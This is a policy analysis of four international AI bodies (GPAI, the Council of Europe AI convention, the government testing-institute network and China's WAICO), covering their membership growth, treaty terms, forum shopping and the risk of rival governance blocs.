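Four international AI bodies that began with some states and left room for others offer evidence about phased membership: the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, the Council of Europe's AI convention, a network of government testing institutes, and the World AI Cooperation Organization. They show how fast states join, which states join, and whether the bodies gain powers as they grow. They can't show whether strict rules survive expansion, because none of the four was designed to inspect frontier developers.

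### The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence

Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a forum in which governments and outside experts study how to develop and use AI responsibly. It began in June 2020 with 15 members: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. The United States had hesitated to join because it feared heavy regulation, but Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, announced in May 2020 that it would. Kratsios rejected "global governance of AI" in New Delhi in 2026, but the United States is still a member of GPAI, presumably because GPAI has no governing power.

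By July 2026 GPAI had 46 member countries plus the European Union, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. It had grown to 29 members by the end of 2022, as countries such as Brazil, Israel and Senegal joined. Another 16 joined in July 2024, when GPAI merged with the AI programme of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich democracies. The merger brought in every OECD country that didn't already belong. Only Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined since.

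The merger solved an administrative problem. The OECD had hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that ran out in December 2023. According to GPAI's plan for the merger (GPAI, 2024), members tried and failed to negotiate a new agreement, and extended the old one by six months. A working group then gave them a choice between finding a secretariat elsewhere and combining with the OECD. The 16 countries that came in through the merger already belonged to the OECD, so this half of GPAI's growth since 2020 is poor evidence that outsiders wanted to join.

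OECD and non-OECD members have equal standing, but most of the money comes from the OECD's core budget. The eight non-OECD members (Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore) each owe €20,000 a year. The total of €160,000 is barely enough to pay two good examiners. An oversight body could also gain members quickly by joining an older organisation, but it would take on that organisation's budget rules and, in the OECD's case, its reputation as a club of rich countries.

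A country that wants to join GPAI today must commit to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate qualified experts. Every existing member must then agree. In the toy model, if each of 47 members is 99% likely to approve an applicant, the chance that all of them approve is only 62%. China would have to meet the human rights condition, and the United States could veto its application.

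GPAI produces reports, databases and workshops, and more than 500 experts contribute to its work. Its members must approve by consensus anything that appears under its name. GPAI cannot demand information from a developer or check what a government tells it. The merger gave it a stable secretariat, lower fees and more members, but no new authority over its members.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

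The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its members negotiated an AI convention with the EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The convention will be the first binding international treaty devoted to AI if it enters into force.

Ten parties, including Britain, the United States and the EU, signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the first day, 5 September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy* shows 11 signatures by the end of 2024, 18 by the end of 2025 and 21 by October 2026. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, and Albania, the most recent signatory, in June 2026.

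The convention needs only five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and would take effect about three months later. By October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, depositing its ratification on 15 May. The EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 15 Council members outside the EU that have signed, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

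A low threshold does not ensure that a treaty takes effect quickly. The convention needs only five ratifications but has still not taken effect after two years, while the Paris Agreement got its 55 in under a year. Each government still has to find time in its legislature for a treaty that few voters have heard of.

The convention's duties also vary. According to the text published by the Council of Europe, parties must apply its rules to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" but can choose how, and must explain its choice in a declaration. Norway declared that it would apply the same obligations to private companies, while Ukraine promised other appropriate measures. The EU said it would use its AI Act, so ratifying required it to do little that was new.

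This flexibility made it easier for countries with very different laws to sign, which fits Gilligan's argument that a treaty need not impose the same duties on everyone. It also makes the convention a weak tool for governing frontier AI. Parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use. A developer could train a dangerous model and keep it inside the company without clearly coming under the treaty.

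Once the convention takes effect, each party must report to a conference of the parties on how it is carrying out its obligations, and must maintain some form of oversight at home. There will be no international inspectors. A country outside the Council that took no part in the negotiations, such as India or Kenya, can join only after the convention is in force and only if all existing parties consent to inviting it.

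### The network of testing institutes

Government testing offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco in November 2024 to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain's AI Security Institute its coordinator. It still had the same ten members. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

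The network's purpose is to help its members test models in comparable ways. Two competent teams can get different results from the same model if they word the questions differently or score the answers by different rules. If an American institute passed a model and a Japanese one failed it, a government would need to know whether the model had behaved differently or the institutes had tested it differently.

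Members had run three joint exercises by the end of 2025:

- **General abilities (published November 2024):** The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on its ability to work in several languages, and on how often it made up information that was not in a text it had been given.
- **Safeguards across languages (2025):** Institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The safeguards tended to work somewhat less well in languages other than English.
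- **AI agents (2025):** Institutes tested systems that carry out tasks on their own, looking at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

These exercises are closer to the work of an oversight body than anything the other three bodies have done. Three institutes finished the first one before the network launched, and they needed no treaty. Kenya's participation is also useful because few people at the leading laboratories can judge whether a safeguard works in Kiswahili.

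But the first two exercises used downloadable models, so they gave little evidence about whether the network could examine the most capable closed models. Some members get early access to those models under agreements with particular companies, but the network has no right to such access and can't transfer it between members. It also can't stop a release or require a developer to fix a fault.

The network has not expanded as supporters of phased membership would like. Its membership did not change between its launch and its renaming, and it doesn't include China, which has since set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association's emergence as a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI. It also says that domestic challenges and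 geopolitical tensions are likely to affect what the association can do.

Full membership for the Chinese association would be politically difficult, but a joint test might not be. The network could publish its method for testing a downloadable model and ask the Chinese researchers to repeat the test. Neither side would have to reveal secrets, and both would learn whether they measure the same dangers in the same way.

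### How the World AI Cooperation Organization grew

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, no country had publicly announced that it would join until 29 signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) described WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that would develop AI "for the benefit of all humanity". UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

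Eight more countries signed two weeks later. Dominica did so on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That makes 37, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists them all:

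- **Asia:** Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam
- **Africa:** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Zambia
- **Latin America and the Caribbean:** Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua and Venezuela
- **Europe:** Belarus, Georgia and Serbia

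Xinhua reported in November that the Chinese government counts 38 founding members. The total had already reached 38 by mid-August, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), which cited the *South China Morning Post*. It is unclear who the 38th founder is. It probably signed in the first half of August, unless it signed in July without an announcement.

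The absentees include the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea, according to KBC's *China positions itself as a leader in global AI governance*. India isn't among the 37 members either. But Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, which are members, are also in GPAI, Kenya is also in the testing network, and Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe convention.

A Chinese government-linked centre estimated that WAICO's 37 members hold nearly half of the world's population and territory, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. The estimate looks high, because national population figures add up to about 40% of the world total. China alone accounts for more than two fifths of the members' combined population. On measures that matter more for frontier AI, the members have three of the eight leading developers counted earlier, all Chinese,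 and perhaps 10–15% of the world's AI computing power, almost all of it China's.

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reported that Beijing plans to expand WAICO greatly, mostly by adding developing countries. The evidence is a private conversation with a Chinese official, but it is consistent with the government's public statements. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China welcomed more members and would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

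### What WAICO's treaty provides

The text of the agreement is public, and Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, reviewed its main articles. They resemble the rules of an ordinary international organisation, except that the threshold for starting is unusually low.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Entry into force | Three ratifications |
| Who can join | Any state, if WAICO's Council approves its application |
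| Decisions | By consensus, or by two thirds of members present and voting if consensus fails |
| Quorum | Two thirds of all members |
| Budget | Annual contributions, donations and income from projects |
| Withdrawal | At least one year's notice |

China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, Xinhua reported, and the foreign ministry called China the first country to ratify. WAICO then needed only two more ratifications, so it could come into existence long before most of its signatories ratify.

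Magliveras worried that very few states could make the organisation's early decisions. If only three states ratified at first, two would make a quorum. Magliveras calculated that one vote in favour could then pass a decision, but two thirds of two votes rounds up to two, so both states would have to agree unless one abstained. Even so, two governments could make decisions for an organisation with "World" in its name.

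The states that ratify early could gain a lasting advantage. The Council has to adopt its rules of procedure and financial regulations, elect a chairperson and set the scale of contributions. If it does so with five members, the other 33 founders will join an organisation whose rules they did not help to write, even though they signed the treaty on the same terms. A signatory that cares about the rules therefore has a reason to ratify quickly. China could avoid resentment by delaying important decisions until, say, 20 states have joined.

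If all 38 founders were members, a quorum would be 26, and if exactly 26 attended and voted, 18 could pass a decision. Magliveras does not mention any extra votes or veto for the founders. China therefore has much less formal control over WAICO than the United States had over Intelsat, where it began with 61% of the votes. China would also need allies to keep an applicant out, since 13 members would have to oppose the application if all 38 voted. The United States is unlikely to apply, but its application could succeed over China's objection.

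China will have influence in other ways. It proposed the organisation, invited its members and hosts the headquarters in Shanghai. China also has far more AI expertise and money than the other members. The treaty lets WAICO accept contributions from governments, companies and individuals, provided that the Council approves them and they do not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese company could, for example, offer the secretariat free computing power, and members with few resources might find the offer hard to refuse.

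The regular contributions will follow the classes that the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, uses to divide its expenses. That system has ten classes, plus one for the poorest countries, and WAICO may also consider a state's level of development. Magliveras reported no budget total, so it isn't yet clear whether WAICO could afford a serious technical staff.

WAICO's stated functions are mostly about development. It is to match countries that need AI with those that supply it, help members train people, coordinate their strategies and technical standards, encourage open-source work and cooperate with the UN. The treaty covers only civilian AI. One of WAICO's purposes is to address AI's risks collectively, but none of the functions Magliveras lists involves testing models or inspecting developers.

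Magliveras thought WAICO might eventually write binding rules that would influence the UN's own work, since the UN has no plans for an AI treaty. Such rules would increase WAICO's authority, but they would still leave open how anyone would check whether China, the member with the most to regulate, was following them.

### What WAICO offers its members

WAICO is the best recent example of a new AI body that recruited dozens of states quickly, in large part because of what it offers. Xi Jinping announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, KBC reported. If the places went only to the 37 participating countries other than China, each would get about 27 a year, which would be noticeable in a country as small as Lesotho but trivial in one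 as large as Indonesia.

The places seem to be for developing countries in general, however, so a state might not have to join WAICO to get them. The same is true of China's best-known models. Anyone can download Kimi K3, for example, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released just before the July conference. In August Chatham House noted that it ranked in the top three on one index of model performance and cost much less to run than the leading American models. By the test in the ten-state example, neither the places nor the models are a club benefit, because China isn't withholding them from outsiders.

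This could change. Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Chatham House. If the Chinese government restricted downloads but exempted WAICO members, other countries would have a strong reason to join. It has shown no sign yet that it intends to do this, and Chatham House expected restrictions to make Chinese models less popular abroad.

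So far, governments may have joined mostly because joining required little of them and gave them a say. The treaty sets no conditions for entry, and WAICO presents itself as a place where developing countries can help write the rules. KBC observed that many of these countries feel they had little influence over the frameworks that richer countries created. Their complaint is reasonable, and a body that finished its standards before inviting them would add to it.

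Independent observers have been cautious about the results. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, a collection of views from European researchers, includes the judgment that China's bid for leadership is still "more aspirational than impactful" but would be a mistake to dismiss. SESEC was unsure whether WAICO would give its members a real say or lead them to adopt Chinese standards. Most members have limited technical capacity, so they may be unable to propose an alternative when China brings a finished draft to a meeting.

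Chatham House also questioned what China means by human control of AI, a principle China is promoting. It argued that in China this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. A standard for human control could therefore mean that an operator can shut a model down, or that a government can decide what the model tells its users. Other countries' willingness to accept WAICO's safety standards may depend on whether WAICO distinguishes between these two kinds of control.

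### Growth in membership and growth in authority

| | GPAI | Council of Europe convention | Testing network | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2020 | Opened for signature in 2024 | 2024 | Signed in 2026 |
| Initial members or signatories | 15 | 10 | 10 | 29 |
| Latest count | 47 | 21 signatories, 1 ratification | 10 | 38 signatories, with China the first to ratify |
| Date of count | July 2026 | October 2026 | December 2025 | November 2026 |
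| Leading AI powers | United States | United States has signed but not ratified | United States | China |
| Binding rules on AI | None | Yes, once in force | None | None so far |
| Main results | Reports and shared expertise | Legal commitments waiting to take effect | Three joint tests by the end of 2025 | A treaty and promises of training |
| Power to inspect | None | None | None | None |

Three of the four have gained members or signatories, but none has gained the power to verify compliance. The Council of Europe convention would create legal duties when it takes effect, but governments wrote those duties into it at the start. GPAI has had the longest to develop, and it has tripled in size without gaining any authority over its members.

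The growth of these bodies suggests that states join readily when membership requires little money and no foreign inspection of their laboratories. Joining GPAI costs a government at most €20,000 a year, unless it already pays through the OECD, and signing WAICO's treaty cost nothing up front. None of these bodies began with strict rules that newcomers could weaken, so their growth is not evidence for or against the nine-state example of how expansion can loosen a standard. It also doesn't show that new members prevented the bodies from becoming stronger.

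The testing network is the only one of these bodies that has not expanded, and it does the most technical work. Its members needed institutes that could take part in a test, which few countries had in 2024. That probably limited its growth more than any rule did. A larger oversight body might have the same difficulty, because 30 new members without examiners would add votes but very little testing capacity.

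Real powers over developers exist mainly in members' own laws. The European Commission belongs to the testing network, but its power to evaluate models comes from the EU's AI Act. The network could help the Commission use that power well by giving it tests that other institutes have already tried. A practical way for a small body to gain authority may be for its members to pass domestic laws that let their regulators demand access to models, then use the body to carry out inspections together.

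All four bodies are young, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had no detailed inspection rules until four years after it began work. But the agency's statute provided for inspectors from the beginning, so its members could expand inspections without first agreeing that the agency should have inspectors. If WAICO's members wanted it to inspect laboratories, they would probably need a new agreement to give it that job, and China's consent would matter more than the consent of the other 37 members.

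## What happens when membership stays partial or splits into rival groups

Governments have founded several AI bodies since 2020, but none is close to including every state. A stricter body, with inspectors and limits on training, might have only partial membership for decades. Developers could then move their work to states outside it, and models that anyone can download could spread from those states to members. Governments could also choose a rival forum with weaker requirements, and the rival forums could become blocs that won't deal with each other.

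### Training runs that move abroad

A rule that applies only on members' territory gives companies a reason to work elsewhere. Without moving its offices, a developer could rent servers in a non-member state, send its data there and bring the finished model home.

Economists call this leakage and measure it by dividing the increase outside a group by the reduction inside it. If members cut training by 40 units and outsiders add 10, leakage is 25%. In 2012 Christoph Böhringer, Edward Balistreri and Thomas Rutherford compared 12 economic models of rich countries cutting their carbon emissions and found leakage of 5% to 19%.

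Leakage at those rates leaves most of a carbon cut intact. It could do more damage in AI, because a training run that moves abroad also escapes inspection. Suppose that without an oversight body, each frontier training run has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident. Inspection lowers this to 1%, but a run that moves abroad has a 3% chance, because the developer is rushing and has left some safety staff behind. If a fifth of the runs move, the average risk is 1.4%, so the body is still worth having. If half move, the average returns to 2%, and if more than half move, the body does more harm than good.

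The clearest recent evidence that developers move training abroad to avoid restrictions comes from export controls. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train AI models on rented servers with Nvidia chips. Washington seems to take this route seriously, since in November 2026 it limited the chips that Chinese customers can rent abroad. No international body has imposed a safety limit on training, so nobody yet knows how developers would respond to one.

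If the United States and China both belonged to the body, a developer would have few places to train outside it, since all other countries together have only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. An AI treaty could also require each member's companies to accept inspection wherever they train, much as parties to the OECD's anti-bribery convention prosecute their own companies for bribes paid abroad. A company could still reincorporate in another country, but this would be slower and more conspicuous than renting servers there.

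### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can copy them. The developer can't recall the copies, and a skilled user can often retrain one to remove its safeguards. The developer's home government can forbid publication beforehand, but once the weights are public, the treaties it has signed do little to control them.

Partial membership works worse for a ban on publishing dangerous models than for a limit on pollution. If nine out of ten similar states cut their emissions, the world gets about nine tenths of the benefit, but a single release can make a dangerous model available everywhere. Suppose four developers outside the body could each build such a model, and each has a 20% chance of publishing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one publishes that year is 59%. If the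 body recruits the home states of two developers and stops both from publishing, the chance falls to 36%. Adding members delays the expected release, which gives hospitals and banks more time to repair their software, but the danger remains until all four developers are covered.

Downloadable models are already strong and popular. Chinese ones have made rapid gains on the closed systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to Uzbekistan's president, said in August 2026 that his country wanted advanced American chips and models as well as China's much cheaper open-source models, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). There is no evidence of how well an international ban on publishing models would hold, because no treaty in force restricts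 their publication.

Members could still forbid cloud companies from hosting a model that had not passed the body's tests. Most businesses would comply, but a criminal could run the model on private servers. The most effective restriction may come from outside any oversight body. If Beijing adopts the limits on foreign downloads that it has been considering, it will close one of the largest sources of downloadable models, even if China never joins such a body.

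### Choosing the weakest forum

Forum shopping means choosing the body whose rules suit you best when several deal with the same subject. A government might do this to spare its companies an expensive test. A body short of members might then relax its tests to attract that government, and its rivals might relax theirs too.

Shipping has had this problem for a century. Every merchant ship must register in a country and follow its safety rules, but owners can choose almost any country. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's tonnage. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker flying the Liberian flag, broke up off Brittany and spilled its whole cargo of oil. In 1982, 14 European countries agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones, whatever flag they flew. They also publish a ranking of flags by how often inspectors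 detain their ships. Liberia and the Marshall Islands now rank well, partly because owners prefer a flag that attracts fewer inspections.

An AI body could copy this by testing a model when its developer wants to sell it in a member state, wherever the developer is based. The EU's power over American developers works in roughly this way. This approach misses models that developers keep inside the laboratory, just as port inspections miss ships that never enter a member state's port.

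Membership figures for AI bodies are weak evidence of forum shopping. WAICO, which has no binding rules, attracted 38 signatories within about a month, while the Council of Europe's binding convention has 21 after two years. But most of WAICO's members could not have signed the convention, because it is not yet open to countries that took no part in negotiating it. After joining WAICO, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa also signed the September 2026 call by Norway and Finland for mandatory testing.

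In 2026, governments seem to have joined whatever was open to them more than they looked for the weakest rules. Joining is easy while signing commits them to so little. Forum shopping will be a more serious danger once one body sends inspectors and another doesn't.

### How rival groups become blocs

Two bodies with different members can exist side by side for years without much harm. They become blocs when belonging to one makes it difficult or impossible to belong to the other. Companies in each group then build for its standards and buy from its suppliers, which makes it more expensive to change sides. Officials lose touch with their counterparts in the other group, and new rules need to be acceptable only to states that already agree with each other.

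The United States has considered making countries choose between its own AI initiative and rival ones. In 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative to secure supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter from the State Department to 35 countries that had signed a related American statement on AI. The draft said membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It did not mention China, but an American official said countries "can't have it both ways".

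The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the State Department meant to send it or whether the wording would change. A week later, the Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) noted that Washington had not publicly adopted the draft's position. Pax Silica is a trade and investment initiative, so excluding a country from it would not exclude that country from an oversight body. But chips and investment are among the main benefits a founding coalition could offer, so a split over access to them would probably extend to safety too.

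WAICO's agreement does not forbid members from joining other groups, as the analyst Anna Sytnik noted in Kommersant. Singapore, which belongs to Pax Silica, was considering an invitation to join WAICO, and Bangladesh had chosen to be an observer. China's doctrine could still make it harder to agree on a common inspection system. *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that in July 2026 China submitted a paper to a UN meeting on "digital sovereignty". China argues in the paper that all countries have the right to choose their own path of technological development, which is hard to reconcile with letting foreign inspectors stop a training run.

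WAICO is also close to existing in law. Russia's decree accepting the agreement took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian business site Klerk. China has already ratified the agreement, so once Russia formally notifies China, WAICO should need only one more state to begin. Once it begins, merging it with another body would mean reconciling two treaties, two secretariats and two sets of officials whose jobs would be at stake.

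### A map of 15 AI institutions

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure how far apart the existing groups are. They read the founding documents of 15 prominent international AI instruments and institutions. They recorded who could join, how open membership was, from 0 (a club) to 1 (universal), and how much each one emphasised closing the gap between rich and poor countries. They also gave each a point for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

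To compare priorities, they scored the emphasis on each of several principles as 0, 0.5 or 1 and combined five of them:

*orientation* = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The result can range from −2 to +3. These are some of the scores:

| Institution or instrument | Orientation | Openness of membership | Development (0–2) | Formal structure (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
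| WAICO, as proposed | +2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| China's 2023 governance initiative | +1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Network of testing institutes | −1 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 |
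| EU AI Act | −2 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues found that WAICO was designed to admit any sovereign state, without a test of political values, and to centre its agenda on development. Only China's own 2023 initiative, a declaration with no organisation behind it, shared all three features. All eight Western and like-minded bodies leaned towards rights and safety, and six of them scored zero on development. The researchers concluded that a second centre of AI governance was forming.

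The broad contrast is convincing, but WAICO's isolation on the map depends on the choice of cutoff. UNESCO's recommendation is equally open, has the same top score for development, and is only half a point below China's initiative on orientation. The formula also lets opposite priorities cancel out. An institution that gives high priority to both development and safety can get the same score as one that prioritizes neither, which matters a lot to anyone looking for common ground.

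The study is a draft from June 2026, a month before WAICO's founders signed their agreement, so it describes WAICO as proposed. Its score of 1 for WAICO's formal structure is out of date, because the treaty provides for a council, a secretariat, contributions and voting rules. Entry is also less open than the top score suggests, because later applicants need the Council's approval. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth in Rio de Janeiro. Their affiliations aren't a reason to reject the scores, which they have published for others to check, but they acknowledge that they haven't formally tested whether independent coders would reach the same ones.

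Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO's members would be mostly developing countries with little presence in Western-led bodies, that its treaty would impose no political conditions on entry, and that its membership would overlap very little with that of the Global Partnership on AI. All three predictions have held up so far.

### The states on both lists

The split looks different if WAICO is compared with the Norwegian and Finnish call. Of the 20 signatory countries that the President of the Republic of Finland listed on 21 September, only Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa are also among WAICO's 37 identified founders. All three were among the 29 that signed in Shanghai on the first day, not the eight that Fudan University recorded as joining two weeks later. The overlap may have grown since, because 12 more states have signed the call and WAICO has a 38th founder.

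Even groups that chose their members at random would share only a few states, so an overlap of three is less striking than it may sound. A group of 20 countries picked at random from the UN's 193 would contain about four of WAICO's 37 (20 × 37 ÷ 193 = 3.8). The same calculation for other groups gives a rough idea of where the real divide is.

| Group | Number of countries | Also in WAICO | Expected by chance |
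|---|---|---|---|
| Original signatories of the September call | 20 | 3 | 4 |
| Pax Silica | 25 | 1 | 5 |
| Global Partnership on AI | 46 | 3 | 9 |
| G7 and EU countries | 31 | 0 | 6 |

WAICO's membership hardly overlaps with the rich countries or with America's technology partners. Its overlap with the states that asked for control of frontier AI is close to what would be expected by chance. Signing a call for safety testing does not yet seem to align a government with one side, which makes that call a better starting point for a wider body than a group of allies.

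However, the leading AI powers and several other large economies are missing from it. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the absent. China and India did sign the nonbinding closing statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, as did Canada, Germany, Finland, Kazakhstan and Kenya, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

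### Whether they can connect the groups

Kazakhstan has the most connections to rival groups. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June 2026, and three weeks later the country signed WAICO's agreement in Shanghai. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explained that it needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. Kazakhstan's uranium also gives it bargaining power, because pushing it out would hurt the United States. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, according to The Times of Central Asia.

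Kazakhstan has shown little sign of giving in. On 18 August, four days after news of the draft letter, its academy of sciences agreed to develop an AI platform for scientific research with its Chinese counterpart, Eurasianet reported. But a country that gets offers from two competitors has reasons both to end their competition and to let it continue. It may work harder to keep its own access to both than to bring them together.

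Kenya is better placed to help with safety itself, because it is the only WAICO member in the network of government testing institutes. Its examiners could run the same test with colleagues from each group and publish both sets of results. South Africa belongs to the G20, where it meets the leaders of both AI powers, but the United States weakened that connection by leaving it off the 2026 guest list.

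These three could begin with something modest, such as a common form for reporting serious AI accidents. The September call includes a request that governments share such reports, and WAICO's functions include coordinating technical standards. If Kenya proposed the same form in both places, neither side would have to accept its rival's text. Hospitals in Nairobi and Oslo could then describe attacks in the same terms, and analysts could see whether the same model was responsible.

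They can't do much more than this unless the large powers want it. Three votes out of 38 would not carry a proposal in WAICO, and Kenya could not get a foreign inspector into a Chinese or American laboratory, however skilful its diplomacy. Smaller states are also easier to pressure than Kazakhstan, because most would have no uranium to bargain with if Washington made them choose between its chips and China's training places.

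### The case for and against several forums

Researchers disagree about whether fragmentation, in which several bodies with different members set rules on the same subject, is a problem. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined the question in *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), drawing on the history of environmental, trade and security agreements. They thought a central body would have more political power and save governments the expense of attending many separate meetings. It could also discourage forum shopping and coordinate policies that affect each other.

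The saving matters most to poor countries. Guey and colleagues cited an inventory of more than 100 AI governance institutions, and new texts keep appearing. The Élysée, for example, published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) in November. A foreign ministry with two AI specialists can't follow a tenth of these closely, so it will often miss the meeting where others settle the details.

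But Cihon, Maas and Kemp also warned that a central body could be slow and brittle, and would struggle to combine demanding rules with wide participation. A badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation if governments were stuck with it. Several forums can try different approaches, and a state that can't get a hearing in one can take its case to another. They expected fragmentation to persist for some time and recommended watching whether the separate bodies began to coordinate themselves.

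Julia Morse and Robert Keohane's *Contested Multilateralism* (2014) describes how governments use this freedom. A dissatisfied coalition can move an issue to an existing institution that favours it more, or create a new one to challenge the old, which Morse and Keohane called "competitive regime creation". Guey and colleagues thought WAICO partly fitted this second description, but that the evidence pointed more strongly to a body where developing countries agree on a common position before taking it elsewhere.

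Competition of this kind can improve the older body. In 2009, 75 states founded the International Renewable Energy Agency, partly because Germany and others thought the International Energy Agency paid too little attention to renewable power. The new agency now has about 170 members and cooperates with the older one. The International Energy Agency has since done much more work on renewables, although the falling cost of solar panels would probably have changed its priorities anyway.

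Having several oversight bodies can help with testing methods. Suppose any new method has a 40% chance of working well. One body that tries a single method will probably fail, but if three bodies each try a different one, there is a 78% chance that at least one method works. The bodies benefit only if they compare results honestly and those whose methods failed adopt one that worked.

Having several oversight bodies makes much less sense for deciding whether to release a dangerous model than for developing tests. If three bodies set different limits and the loosest limit proves unsafe, the other two can learn from the mistake but can't recall a model already released. The strongest case is therefore for many forums that develop and compare tests, and a single set of limits on the few activities that could harm everyone.

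### How two European trade groups converged

Europe had rival trade groups in the 1960s. Six countries had founded the European Economic Community, which had a common tariff on outside goods and whose institutions could make binding law. Britain wanted a looser free-trade area for all of Western Europe, but France ended the talks in 1958. Britain, Austria, Denmark, Norway, Portugal, Sweden and Switzerland then founded the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) in 1960. EFTA removed tariffs on industrial goods traded between its members but let each member set its own tariffs on goods from other countries.

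Britain applied to join the Community in August 1961, little more than a year after EFTA began work. French president Charles de Gaulle blocked its entry in 1963 and again in 1967. Britain and Denmark joined in 1973, Portugal in 1986, and Austria and Sweden in 1995, by which time the Community had become part of the European Union. Five of the seven founders of EFTA, the looser group, had therefore moved to the stricter one. Norwegian voters rejected membership twice, and Switzerland has also stayed out.

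Countries left EFTA for the Community in large part because the Community's market was bigger. Its six founders had about 170 million people and EFTA's founders about 90 million, and Austria and Switzerland already sold more to the six than to their EFTA partners. Access to the Community's market was a club benefit that grew with membership. Each country that moved made that market larger and EFTA's smaller, which gave the remaining EFTA members more reason to follow.

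EFTA's loose design made it easier for members to switch to the Community. They had no common tariff to dismantle, and each could negotiate with the Community alone. When Britain and Denmark left, the Community made free-trade agreements with the remaining EFTA countries, so the old barriers did not return. The European Economic Area extended most of the single market's rules to Norway and Iceland in 1994, and later to Liechtenstein. The founders of an AI body could keep the same options open by letting members make agreements with outsiders, whereas the American draft letter would restrict such agreements.

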